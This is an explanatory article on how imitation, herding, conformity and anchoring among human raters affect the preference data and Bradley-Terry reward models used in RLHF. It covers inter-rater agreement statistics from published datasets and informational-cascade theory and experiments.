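# Imitation and herding in the human preference data used to train reward models

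## How people's choices become a reward, and why independence matters

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, chiefly language models, on people's judgements of their output. Developers pay raters (also called annotators or labelers) to compare answers a model has written. They then fit a second model, the reward model, to predict those comparisons, and train the first model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

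The usual way of fitting a reward model assumes that each person chose independently of everyone else, but people do not reliably do this. They look at what others picked, learn what a supervisor wants to see, and judge the second thing they read against the first. How much this harms a reward model depends on how companies collect the choices and how the fitting formula uses them.

Developers ask people to compare answers because nobody has managed to write down a formula for a good one. In the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert gives this as the reason the method exists and adds that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

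### From the screen to the score

OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, is a well-documented early case, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022). The team hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. The contractors then ranked alternative outputs for the same prompt, and the team trained a reward model on these rankings, which covered about 33,000 prompts. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model so that its answers received more reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. A team can repeat the ranking and reinforcement learning steps with fresh comparisons of the newest model's outputs.

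In *Lecture 2* of a course that accompanies the textbook, Lambert compares two responses to a prompt asking for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. Response A names Rayleigh scattering and explains that molecules in the air scatter the shorter, blue wavelengths more. Response B attributes the colour to how light interacts with "the atmosphere and stuff". A rater reads both and picks A.

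Raters sometimes record more than which response they prefer. Anthropic's early work on Claude used an eight-point scale, from "A much better" to "B much better", with no option for a tie. Lambert notes that the developers still reduced these ratings to a binary signal before training. Each example given to the reward model contains a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. Training doesn't use the rater's reasons, how long they hesitated, or what else they could see.

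The reward model is typically a language model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number. To get from two such numbers to a choice, developers use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Give each response a positive strength $p$, and let the chance that someone chooses A be A's share of the total, $p_A/(p_A+p_B)$. Writing each strength as $e^{r}$, so that the score $r$ can be any number, gives the Bradley-Terry model in its usual form:

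$$P(A \text{ chosen over } B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(r_A-r_B))}$$

Equal scores give each option a 50% chance of being chosen. If 60% of people choose A, the gap between the scores is $\ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41$; if 90% do, it is $\ln 9 = 2.20$. Only the gap matters, so adding a hundred to both scores doesn't change the probabilities. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, points out that the added amount can differ between prompts. Comparisons within prompts therefore don't set a common zero across prompts, so a score of 3 has no meaning on its own.

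Training consists of making the recorded choices as probable as possible under this formula. For one row, the quantity to minimise is

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Suppose the untrained model gives both sky answers the same score. The loss is $\ln 2$, about 0.69, and the training step pushes A's score up and B's down. The strength of the push equals the probability the model had assigned to the rater choosing B, which is 0.5 here. If A's score had already been 2.20 higher than B's, the push would have been 0.1.

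Now put the same pair to ten raters, and let six choose A. Write $P$ for the model's current probability of A. Each of the six labels pushes the gap up with strength $1-P$ and each of the other four pushes it down with strength $P$, so the pushes cancel when $6(1-P) = 4P$. That happens at $P = 0.6$, which is the gap of 0.41 again. The score gap is a headcount, put through a logarithm. (Real datasets seldom have ten labels on one pair. The network pools across pairs that resemble each other, which blurs the headcount without changing its nature.)

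### What the formula takes for granted

That headcount shows which answer people think is better only if each rater prefers one of the two answers, each label matches the rater's preference, and the labels are independent of one another given the scores.

In *Lecture 8*, Lambert doubts that people meet even the requirement of having a preference. He argues that preferences drift during and after labelling and depend on context and how the question is framed. Raters who do have a preference can also choose a label that doesn't match it if the instructions or the pay encourage a different choice.

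Fitting the reward model assumes that raters choose independently. The developer adds up the losses of all the rows, and because each loss is a negative log probability, this amounts to multiplying the probabilities of the individual choices. Multiplying is correct only if, once the scores are known, one rater's choice carries no further information about another's. Ten raters who all choose A may still meet this condition, because the formula predicts near-unanimity whenever A's score is far above B's. But when one rater chooses A *because* another did, the label adds to the count without adding a judgement. If enough raters do this, the score can end up reflecting the first few choices.

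Treating related comparisons as independent can make a reward model overfit. To save time, Ouyang and colleagues had each contractor rank between four and nine responses to a prompt, then split each ranking into pairs. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairs, all from one person at one sitting. The team found these pairs "very correlated", and when it shuffled them into the dataset as if they were separate observations, the reward model overfitted within a single pass. The team then kept all the pairs from one prompt together and averaged their losses, and accuracy on held-out data then improved a good deal. This fix required a record of which pairs belonged together, and no such record exists when two raters have copied each other.

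A further assumption is that one score per response works for everybody. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a theoretical survey, lists two ways in which this fails. People's choices can run in a circle, with A over B, B over C and C over A, which no set of scores can reproduce. Raters also differ from one another, and the survey cites a proof that pairwise choices alone cannot reveal what mix of tastes produced them. For that, raters would have to rank three or more responses. The proof concerns taste, not copying, but it suggests that raters' motives may also be hard to infer from pairwise choices.

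### Four reasons for the same label

*Imitation* is the general term for choosing or valuing something because others do. In *herding*, later choosers imitate earlier ones, so their labels are no longer independent. Economists call this an informational cascade when it is rational for each newcomer to ignore their own evidence and follow. *Conformity* means matching others to fit in or avoid a penalty, whatever one privately thinks. *Anchoring* occurs when a value or option seen first pulls a later judgement towards it, and it can happen without other people.

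Suppose four raters get the sky comparison and all choose A. Ana reads both answers and thinks A is better because it names the mechanism. Ben knows no physics, sees on his screen that two earlier raters picked A, and trusts their judgment. Chidi prefers B, which he thinks would suit a child, but he chooses A because the project pays a bonus for matching the majority and he expects the majority to pick A. Dora happens to read A first, and B seems vague after it. If she had read B first, she would have found it adequate and A fussy.

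These four rows are identical, so each pushes the reward model in the same direction. The labels differ only in what would have changed them. Ben might have chosen either response if he hadn't seen the earlier picks. Chidi would have chosen B without the bonus, and Dora would have chosen B if the order had been swapped. Ana would have needed a reason to change her label, such as a demonstration that A gets the physics wrong.

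Agreement alone is not evidence of imitation. If all four raters had been like Ana, they would have agreed just as completely, because they would all have found the same answer better. This shared taste breaks no assumption, since each rater would still have judged the two answers separately.

Dora's case also differs from Ben's and Chidi's because a developer can easily address it by randomising the order of A and B. If A always comes first, anchored raters will agree with one another even though nobody has copied anyone. If the order is random, about half the raters who share her weakness will lean towards A and half towards B. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of the method to language models, randomised the order of the samples for its final evaluation.

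### How other people get into the data

Ben can copy earlier picks only if his screen shows them, and commercial labelling seldom provides such a screen. Most comparisons in the InstructGPT data were labelled by only one contractor each, which Ouyang and colleagues attribute to cost, so there was no earlier label to copy. Cohere's *Command A* (2025), a technical report on a language model for businesses, describes a majority vote of at least three annotators for preferences about tool use. Such a vote is worth paying for only if the annotators judge separately. Two companies can't establish what the whole industry does, but nothing in either account suggests that raters could see their colleagues' answers as they worked.

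So most of the dependence must come from other sources, the most direct being public voting. Sites where people vote on posts and answers commonly display the running count, so a voter like Ben can see it before he votes. Developers have turned such votes into preference data.

Training is a less conspicuous reason that raters' judgments aren't independent. The 2019 team gave its labelling company instructions and about 100 of its own example comparisons. Three years later, Ouyang and colleagues wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered contractors' questions in a shared chat room. According to Lambert, a typical contract now begins with weeks of calibration, in which the buyer and vendor narrow down what they want, and the buyer expects to throw out more of the early batches than of later ones. Raters need this training, because a rater who doesn't understand the task produces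 useless labels. But it means that raters on a project have learned what a good answer looks like from the same few people, and those who are paid according to their agreement with others also have Chidi's motive.

Machines can influence preference labels before the rater decides, by suggesting an answer on the screen, or afterwards, by relabelling the pairs. Cohere first trained its reward model on about 4 million lower-quality pairs relabelled by an ensemble of existing reward models, so the ensemble's mistakes could recur across all of them. It then trained the model on about 350,000 better pairs, whose labels came partly from the strength of human preferences and partly from ensembles. Cohere fixed some of these labels, using 0.999 for pairs it regarded as a gold standard and 0.5 for gold-standard ties. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, 0.999 corresponds to a score gap of 6.9, the gap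 that would follow if 999 out of 1,000 people chose the same answer, although nobody showed those pairs to that many people.

Finally, raters bring habits with them. Lambert lists a liking for long answers, certain formatting, particular opening words, and being agreed with. If every rater likes long answers to the same degree, for example, the labels can be perfectly independent given the scores, but the scores will be wrong because the reward model has learned to treat length as quality. If only some raters do, their labels will be correlated in a way that one score per response cannot capture. In either case, collecting more labels from the same people will not help.

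### Human labels in 2026

Language models now do much of the preference labelling, picking the better response in place of a person. Lambert writes in *Lecture 7* that this AI feedback became "the default" after some early debate about whether it worked. Price is a large part of the reason. He estimates that a human preference on one prompt costs one to ten dollars or more, and a model's less than a cent. In mathematics and programming, developers can often check the answer directly instead of collecting preferences. Cohere used checkable rewards there and kept preference pairs for areas such as safety and multilingual work.

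Lambert reports, however, that the leading laboratories still treat human data as a competitive advantage, even though academic tests find AI labels about as good. He also reports that later research favours sending the hard cases to people and the rest to a model. Demand for people's votes in evaluation is growing too. By his account, Arena, a public site where visitors compare two models' answers, was selling such comparisons to companies at a rate of about $100 million a year in 2026. Lambert has bought human data himself, but he is describing closed companies from outside. The "default" describes common practice without giving the share of human labels in any leading model, and Lambert says the balance in the latest models is unknown.

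AI feedback does not solve the independence problem either. Lambert repeats a rule of thumb from the early debates that human labels are noisy but have little bias, and AI labels are the reverse. A million labels from one judge model share that model's biases, so treating them as a million independent opinions is a worse mistake than doing the same with labels from a million people, some of whom had seen each other's answers.

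Outsiders can check very little of this. As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model whose makers have released all of its human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The largest recent public sets are NVIDIA's HelpSteer collections. A small commercial contract for preference data costs about half a million dollars and lasts about six weeks, and its default terms often forbid the buyer from publishing the data. Anyone looking for imitation would want to know who labelled what, in which order, and what they could see at the time. For the most widely used models, those records are private, if the companies keep them.

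## How far raters disagree with one another

Two people who compare the same pair of AI responses often pick different ones. In three early RLHF projects, they disagreed on roughly 23% to 37% of pairs. Raters who copy one another disagree less, so anyone looking for imitation in preference data has to know how much raters would disagree without copying, and why.

### What an agreement rate measures

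The agreement rate is the share of items on which two raters give the same label. Raters who flipped coins would agree on half of all two-way comparisons, so a rate of 63% is less impressive than it sounds. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement rate, and $p_e$ is the rate expected if each rater kept their own mix of labels but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. If both raters choose A and B equally often, $p_e$ is 0.5, and 63% agreement gives $\kappa = 0.13/0.5 = 0.26$. Chance agreement is higher when both raters use one label much more often than the other. Two raters who each mark 90% of responses "safe" at random will agree 82% of the time, with a kappa of 0.

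A kappa of 0.26 is still compatible with a clear majority on every pair. Suppose each pair has a more popular response, and every rater independently picks it with the same probability $q$. Two raters agree if both pick the popular response or both pick the other one:

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2 = 0.63 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q = \frac{1+\sqrt{0.26}}{2} \approx 0.755$$

When choices are balanced, $\kappa = (2q-1)^2$, so the number under the root is kappa itself. Three raters in four pick the popular response, which corresponds to a Bradley-Terry score gap of about 1.13 on every pair.

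But a very different dataset would also produce 63% agreement. Raters could all agree on 26% of the pairs and choose at random on the other 74%, since $0.26 + 0.74 \times 0.5 = 0.63$. The correct gap in reward scores would be huge on about a quarter of the pairs and zero on the rest. Two labels per pair can't distinguish this dataset from the first, and four labels barely can, because raters would split two against two on 21% of pairs in the first dataset and 28% in the second.

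A reward model that always picked the response most raters preferred would predict individual labels correctly 75.5% of the time in the first dataset and 63% of the time in the second. A model with 63% accuracy therefore has much room to improve on the first dataset but none on the second.

### Three early projects

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., OpenAI, 2020) compared paid labelers' choices between summaries of Reddit posts with the researchers' own choices. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., OpenAI, 2022) measured agreement among the labelers who produced the InstructGPT training data, and among a separate "held-out" group from the same vendors who had not taken the screening test. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones, Ndousse et al., Anthropic,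 2022) compared crowdworkers with researchers on about 320 examples.

The last two columns below apply the formulas above, and so assume balanced choices, no ties and the same $q$ for everyone.

| Project | Whose choices | Agreement | Kappa | $q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | labelers and researchers | 77% | 0.54 | 0.867 |
| | researchers among themselves | 73% | 0.46 | 0.839 |
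| | labelers among themselves | 72% | 0.44 | 0.832 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | training labelers among themselves | 72.6% | 0.45 | 0.836 |
| | held-out labelers among themselves | 77.3% | 0.55 | 0.869 |
| Bai and colleagues | crowdworkers and researchers | about 63% | 0.26 | 0.755 |

In the summarisation project, the researchers agreed with one another no more often than the labelers agreed with them, even though the researchers had written the instructions. Poor labeler training therefore can't be the main explanation for the disagreement. Stiennon and colleagues attributed much of it to the comparisons being difficult and subjective. Agreement ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labelers on the hardest comparisons, which were between two outputs of the same model, to about 85% for the most proficient labelers on the easiest.

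Bai and colleagues described their agreement rate as poor compared with those of the two OpenAI projects. Any of three differences could explain the gap. They largely let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" meant, selected them for the quality of their writing rather than for agreement, and had them judge open-ended conversations, which leave more room for taste than summaries do.

The summarisation data also roughly indicate which of the two imaginary datasets is more realistic. When Stiennon and colleagues took the majority label of three labelers, agreement with researchers rose from 72% to 77%. If every pair had an equally clear favourite, the formula predicts a rise to 78%. If raters were either unanimous or choosing at random, agreement would not rise, because the majority of several random choices is still random. So, provided the labelers judged independently, these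 labels look more like a moderate preference on most pairs than a mixture of unanimous and random choices.

Ouyang and colleagues tested whether a reward model can predict the choices of labelers it wasn't trained on. They divided their labelers into five groups and trained models on four groups at a time. The models predicted 72.4% of the choices of labelers in their training data and 69.6% of the choices of the group left out. A reward model predicted a labeler's choice about as well as another labeler's choice did. The small drop suggests that the groups shared most of their standards, but they also shared instructions and a chat room.

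### Newer datasets and other ways of counting

Many newer datasets record how strongly a rater prefers a response, or have raters score each response on a scale. Their makers often report a quadratic-weighted kappa, which penalises a disagreement by the square of its size:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

$O_{ij}$ is the share of items that one rater scores $i$ and the other scores $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is the share expected by chance. Weighted kappa penalizes a four-point gap sixteen times as heavily as a one-point gap. Raters who often differ by a single point can therefore have a high weighted kappa and a low unweighted kappa, so the two aren't interchangeable.

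NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports a weighted kappa of 0.465 for the helpfulness scores its annotators first gave. NVIDIA raised this to the published figure of 0.706 by keeping only the three closest ratings of each response and removing annotators it did not trust. Its successor, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), contains 40,476 comparisons on general, scientific, programming and multilingual tasks, with a weighted kappa above 0.8 in every category.

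Agreement figures also depend on how ties and near misses are counted. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), an evaluation of openly available chat models, reports an agreement of 0.72 between two annotators, with half a point given when only one of them called a tie. Stiennon and colleagues had excluded such comparisons, so their 72% is not directly comparable. *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (Son, Ko and colleagues, 2024) reports that two ratings of the same Korean answer were identical or one point apart in 83.85% of cases. On its five-point scale, two people choosing scores at random, with each score equally likely, would be that close 52% of the time.

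### Which pairs divide raters

None of these figures shows which pairs people disagree about. Until recently outsiders could hardly tell, because public preference datasets gave only one label per pair, either from a single annotator or merged from several. For *Diverging Preferences* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues persuaded the makers of two datasets to let them release the individual annotations. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, who marked one response as slightly or significantly better, or called a tie. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five annotators each, who scored every response from 1 to 5. The researchers treated a one-point difference in HelpSteer2 scores as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one.

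Zhang and colleagues called a pair *diverging* if annotators disagreed about which response was better, leaving out pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. They found that 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverge. Weighted kappa is 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. The HelpSteer2 figure is far below the published 0.706, partly because they restored the discarded ratings and partly because they measured agreement on the difference between two scores, which contains the noise of both.

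These shares depend on how many people rate each pair. If four raters each pick the popular response 90% of the time, any two of them agree on 82% of pairs, but all four fail to agree on 34%. People may hold opposed views on a diverging pair, or three may have agreed while the fourth made a mistake. The researchers had to read the pairs to tell these cases apart.

Zhang and colleagues drew up a list of ten causes of disagreement from 100 pairs of responses that had divided raters in each of two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Three of them then labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset to test whether they could apply the list consistently, and reached moderate agreement, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58. A pair could have several causes. The most common was length, which played a part in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases. For example, one MultiPref prompt asks whether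 a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two responses run to 356 words and 53. Formatting played a part in 20% and 32% of cases, an ambiguous prompt in 20% and 22%, and factual errors and broken outputs in only 14% and 24%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that individual taste or interpretation influenced more than three quarters of the disagreements.

That conclusion depends on researchers inferring a rater's reasons from the responses. If one response is seven times as long as the other and a bored rater clicks the wrong button, the disagreement will look like a difference of taste about length. The study shows that most diverging pairs contain something reasonable people could disagree about, but not how often raters disagreed for that reason.

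### Error, unclear tasks, interpretations and values

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) divides disagreement into noise and signal. Noise comes from inattention, vague guidelines and mistakes, while signal arises when the task requires raters to draw on their own beliefs and experience. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of annotator disagreement, distinguishes random from systematic variation. Having more people label the same pair tends to cancel out random slips but does not remove systematic differences.

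Disagreement over an unclear task is harder to classify as error or legitimate difference. One HelpSteer2 prompt tells the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response describes the software in the first person, and the other acts as the server and prints a command prompt. Both are fair readings of the request. Zhang and colleagues count such cases as legitimate differences of interpretation, whereas a project manager might consider the prompt defective and ask for a clearer one. The share of disagreement that counts as error depends on which view is right.

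Raters who understand the prompt can also disagree about what "better" means. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 61.65% of the time when they gave one overall preference. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. If one response gives risky instructions and the other declines, two raters may agree about which is more helpful and which is safer, but still choose differently overall because they weigh the two qualities differently. Asking about the two qualities separately removes that source of disagreement. But even 69% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.38 if choices are balanced, so most of the disagreement had other sources.

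Some disagreements are about values. One MultiPref prompt is a request for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One response rejects the premise and the other offers a list. Clearer guidelines could make everyone choose the same response, but only by telling raters which value to apply. In *Position* (2025), Xu, Santosh T.Y.S.S and Plank argue that dataset makers should preserve this kind of variation for its own sake. They use "error" only for labels given for an invalid reason, such as a misread instruction or a fault in the interface. They admit that the two are hard to separate in practice, and a bare label doesn't record the rater's reason.

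### How reward models score divided pairs

Zhang and colleagues then trained reward models on both datasets, starting from Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. They trained one model on the majority label for each pair and another on every annotator's label, and measured how strongly each favoured one response over the other in new pairs.

On MultiPref, the model trained on majority labels gave its preferred response an average probability of 0.786 when annotators had agreed and 0.798 when they had diverged. Training on all the labels made the model less confident, but its confidence was still nearly the same on both kinds of pair, at 0.669 and 0.663. On HelpSteer2, both kinds of model were slightly more confident when annotators had agreed, as they should be, at 0.751 against 0.722 with majority labels and 0.718 against 0.678 with all labels.

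The team also tested whether a small score gap could indicate that people disagree. They measured how often a randomly drawn, strongly diverging pair had a smaller gap than a randomly drawn high-agreement pair. An uninformative measure would give 50%. The rate was between 44% and 49% for the Bradley-Terry models, and 49% and 40% for two much larger public reward models on MultiPref.

For a new pair, a score gap reflects a headcount only if the network can infer from the text how people would divide, and these networks had not learned to do that. Good calibration doesn't show that a network has learned it, because calibration is an average over all pairs with the same gap. Bai and colleagues found that their helpfulness models were very well calibrated, meaning that when the score gap implied a 75% chance of a response being chosen, crowdworkers chose it about 75% of the time. Some of those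 pairs could still be unanimous and others evenly split.

Another difficulty would remain even with better training. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that a Bradley-Terry model can express disagreement only by shrinking the score gap. A gap of zero can mean either that raters are indifferent or that half strongly prefer A and half strongly prefer B.

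One remedy is to give each response a distribution of rewards, with a mean $r$ and a standard deviation $s$. The probability of choosing response 1 over response 2 becomes

$$P(1 \text{ chosen over } 2) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r_1 - r_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large $s$ marks a response that divides people. Zhang and colleagues trained a model of this kind that predicted choices as accurately as the ordinary ones and ranked the diverging pair correctly 61.5% of the time on MultiPref and 58.2% on HelpSteer2. That beats a coin, though not by enough to trust it with any single pair.

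Fang and colleagues prove that pairwise choices alone can't determine the means and standard deviations, because multiplying them all by ten leaves every choice probability unchanged. They add labels showing whether each response clears a low and a high quality threshold, and prove that two thresholds are enough. They call these thresholds anchors, a term unrelated to anchoring in psychology. Existing datasets seldom contain such labels, so the team generated them with other reward models and with language models acting as judges, which makes the estimate of how far people disagree depend partly on model outputs.

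Replacing the raters with a language model doesn't avoid the problem either. Zhang and colleagues had one judge the MultiPref pairs and allowed it to declare ties. It picked a winner in 73.8% of the diverging pairs and 73.1% of those where people agreed. They also identified the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark that uses a language model as the judge. For 21 of these prompts, the disagreement was over whether to comply or refuse, and the judge preferred the complying response every time.

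### When several answers are acceptable

A forced choice between two responses also hides cases in which a rater would have been happy with both. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about when Malaysia became independent. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, and Malaysia was formed in 1963 with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore, so either year can be right depending on how the question is understood. If 60% of raters choose 1957, a majority vote records 1957 as the better answer, and 1963 looks the same in the data as a wrong answer.

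To see how often this happens, Chua and colleagues let raters accept as many responses as they liked. Twenty Malaysian participants read prompts about local topics such as religion, language and work, each with three responses from different language models. They marked each response acceptable or not and gave a short reason for each judgment. Three participants judged the responses to each of 107 prompts. On 85 of the prompts (79%), at least two of the three responses were each acceptable to a majority of raters. Keeping only one winner per prompt would have discarded the other acceptable responses.

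The 79% is weaker evidence of hidden consensus than it looks. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 responses they rated, or 65%. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more responses accepted by a majority. We therefore can't tell from the 79% whether participants agreed that several answers were acceptable or were just inclined to accept most responses. Chua and colleagues considered indiscriminate acceptance, and found that participants who accepted more responses were no less likely to side with the majority. The participants' written reasons are better evidence. In one case, two of three people accepted a response that interpreted a village proverb as a gentle cultural invitation, while all three accepted another that gave practical advice.

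The study also reports that response A won 57 prompts, B won 36 and C won 14, although B had the most acceptances overall. Ties probably explain much of this mismatch, because on 44 of the prompts no single response had the most acceptances and an arbitrary rule picked the winner.

The argument about forced choice doesn't depend on the 79% figure. In 70% of their judgements, participants accepted more than one response, but a two-way comparison would have made them pick a favourite. A Bradley-Terry model gives the runner-up a lower score, whereas a majority vote discards it. But reinforcement learning then trains the language model towards the highest score, so a narrow preference between two good answers can lead the model to give only one of them.

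### What high agreement can mean

High agreement is often a sign that the case is clear. In the summarisation data, raters agreed most when one summary was plainly better.

The highest agreement rate in that project, though, was about 95%, among researchers judging comparisons they had discussed. They agreed about 80% of the time on the easiest comparisons. Discussion may have exposed details that one of them had missed, but it may also have led the less confident researcher to defer to the other. The 95% figure fits both explanations. The labelers could also learn from others or defer to them. Stiennon and colleagues gave them a chat room to discuss difficult comparisons and, during training, showed them which summary the researchers had chosen and why.

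Raters who never speak to each other can still rely on a common source. For *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, students agreed on 70% of helpfulness comparisons and 86% of harmlessness comparisons. Before choosing, they had read lists of "key features" for each prompt, including five that a language model had written, and picked the five features they thought most important. Harmlessness may be easier to judge, or the lists may have led the students to the same choices. A second group working without the lists would have helped show which.

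Copying can raise agreement between raters as much as better judgement does. If two raters independently pick the popular response 75.5% of the time, they agree on 63% of pairs. If the second rater instead copies the first on a quarter of the pairs and judges independently on the rest, agreement rises to $0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.63$, or 72%, which is about the rate among the OpenAI labelers. Independent raters would also reach 72% if they improved until they picked the popular response 83% of the time. The agreement rate alone therefore can't distinguish raters whose labels have become more informative from a pair in which a quarter of the second rater's labels add no new information.

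## Why people follow earlier choices, and what that does to a reward estimate

Raters may copy earlier choices because they take them as evidence, as Ben does, or because they are paid to match the majority, as Chidi is. Economists have worked out what happens when everyone behaves like Ben, and psychologists have run experiments on people who were at least partly like Chidi. This research didn't involve AI responses, but together it shows how a few early choices can decide many later ones.

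### Learning from earlier choices

Banerjee (1992) and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) introduced the theory of informational cascades. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) reviews the thirty years of research that followed. The simplest model it describes is easy to apply to raters.

Suppose raters compare the same two answers one after another. One answer is better, and at the outset either is equally likely to be. Each rater reads both and forms an impression, which favours the better answer 70% of the time. Raters' mistakes are independent. Each rater sees the earlier choices, but not the impressions behind them, and wants to pick the better answer.

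An impression favouring A multiplies the odds that A is better by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, and one favouring B divides them by 7/3, so one of each leaves the odds unchanged.

The first rater has only her own impression and follows it. If she picks A, everyone after her knows that her impression favoured A. If the second rater's impression also favours A, he picks A too. If it favours B, his evidence is evenly balanced, and we assume he follows his own impression. So his choice also reveals his impression.

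Now suppose both have picked A. For the third rater, the odds in favour of A are $(7/3)^2 = 49/9$, or a probability of 84.5%. If her own impression favours B, the odds fall to $49/9 \times 3/7 = 7/3$, but A is still 70% likely to be better, so she picks A. She would also have picked A if her impression had favoured it, so the fourth rater learns nothing from her choice and faces the same decision. He picks A as well, and so does everyone after him. The hundredth rater sees ninety-nine votes for A, but only the first two give any information about whether A is better.

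If the first two raters disagree, their impressions cancel out and the third rater is in the same position as the first. A cascade therefore begins as soon as one answer leads by two votes. Each rater in the cascade chooses the answer most likely to be right given what they can see, so it can form without anyone being careless or timid.

### How often a cascade is wrong

Taking the raters two at a time gives the error rate. Both impressions are right with probability 0.49 and wrong with probability 0.09. In the remaining 42% of cases they split and the process starts again. The chance that the cascade settles on the worse answer is therefore

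$$\frac{0.09}{0.49+0.09} = 15.5\%$$

The number of raters doesn't appear in this formula. On average, about 3.4 people reveal their impressions before the cascade starts, and nobody does afterwards. When raters judge separately, a majority of five is wrong 16.3% of the time and a majority of eleven is wrong 7.8% of the time. A cascade of a thousand people is therefore about as reliable as five separate raters.

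Following earlier choices helps the individual rater, who is right 84.5% of the time when joining a cascade but would be right only 70% of the time alone. A project manager who checked each label against a known answer would find that showing raters the earlier choices had made them more accurate. But whoever combines the labels loses information, because the followers' own impressions never reach the dataset. Bikhchandani and colleagues call this an information externality, because each person does what is best for themselves and ignores how much an honest report would help those who come later.

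The order in which raters arrive also affects which response a cascade favors. Four raters whose impressions run A, A, B, B start a cascade on A, but the same four in reverse order start one on B.

The 15.5% also depends on what people do when their evidence is balanced. Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues, in *Self-correcting Information Cascades*, give a general formula. If impressions are right with probability $q$, and a rater with balanced evidence follows their own impression with probability $t$, the chance of ending in a wrong cascade is

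$$\frac{(1-q)(1-tq)}{1-2tq(1-q)}$$

With $q = 0.7$ and $t = 1$, this gives 15.5%. If balanced raters toss a coin instead, $t$ is 0.5 and the figure rises to 24.7%, because the second rater sometimes votes for A despite an impression that favoured B, and the third rater can't tell. In Goeree and colleagues' experiments, people with balanced evidence followed their own about 85% of the time, which would give 18.9%. Later raters therefore benefit when the second rater is a little overconfident in their own impression.

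A slightly better-informed first rater can make the group less accurate. Suppose everyone knows that she is right 71% of the time and the others 70%. The second rater should then defer to her even when his own impression disagrees, and so should everyone after him. The whole group now relies on one person's impression and is wrong 29% of the time, nearly twice as often as before. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that judges of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, voted in inverse order of seniority, which kept junior judges from deferring to senior ones. A labelling project that showed its best annotator's answer first would encourage the other annotators to defer.

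### Cascades in the laboratory

In *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, Anderson and Holt (1997) tested the theory with urns. In each round, they picked one of two urns without telling the six participants which. Participants took turns seeing a private draw from that urn, and each then publicly guessed which urn it was, having heard the earlier guesses. The draws pointed to the right urn two thirds of the time, and correct guesses earned money.

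Cascades did form, but they were less stable than in the theory. Goeree and colleagues found that a cascade started and lasted to the end in 64% of 45 sequences, while in 27% at least one cascade started and then broke. Participants whose own draw contradicted a cascade went against it more than a quarter of the time, although in the theory they never would.

Six people may be too few to show whether a cascade lasts, so Goeree and colleagues ran sequences of 20 and 40 students at Caltech and UCLA, paying a dollar for a correct guess and ten cents for a wrong one. The draws were right either five ninths or two thirds of the time. Each of the 322 sequences had at least one cascade, and in 297 of them (92%) a cascade later broke.

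In 84% of breaks, the person who broke the cascade had a private draw that contradicted it, so the break gave later participants a reason to reconsider. After a wrong cascade broke, the next one was correct more than 21% of the time, but after a correct cascade broke, the next one was wrong less than 6% of the time. Long sequences therefore tended to move towards the right answer.

Goeree and colleagues explain this with a model in which people make mistakes, but less often when they would lose more by them, and know that others do the same. People whose own evidence contradicts a cascade expect to lose less by going against it, so they do it more often. Every choice then reveals a little about the chooser's evidence, and beliefs converge on the truth if the sequence is long enough. Srivathsan, Cranefield and Pitt (2021), in *A Bayesian model of information cascades*, reach a similar conclusion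 by simulation. Their simulated choosers picked each option with a probability that matched the weight of evidence for it. Cascades still occurred when private evidence was right 80% or 90% of the time. With weaker evidence, the result was often a lopsided split instead, in which one option was more popular than the private evidence alone would have made it.

How reassuring this is about the 70% example depends on small differences in how accurate people's evidence is. When draws were right two thirds of the time, a cascade formed and never broke in only 12 of 90 sequences of twenty people. In one extra session, where draws were right three quarters of the time, this happened in 28 of 30 sequences. One session is weak evidence, but it suggests that cascades could be quite durable among raters who are moderately good at the task.

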